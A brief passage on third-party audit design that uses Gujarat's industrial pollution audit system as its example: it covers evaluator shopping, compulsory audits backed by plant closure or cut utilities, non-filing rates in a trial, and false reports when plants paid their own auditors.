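If all evaluators insisted on the same minimum terms, a company couldn't get easier terms by choosing another evaluator. A law could go further and make audits compulsory, as Gujarat did even under its old system. The regulator there could close a plant or cut off its water and electricity for failing to submit an audit report. About 28 per cent of the plants in the trial still filed no report in the first year, though some disputed that the rule applied to them. Many of the reports filed under the old system were false because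 the plants could choose and pay their auditors.
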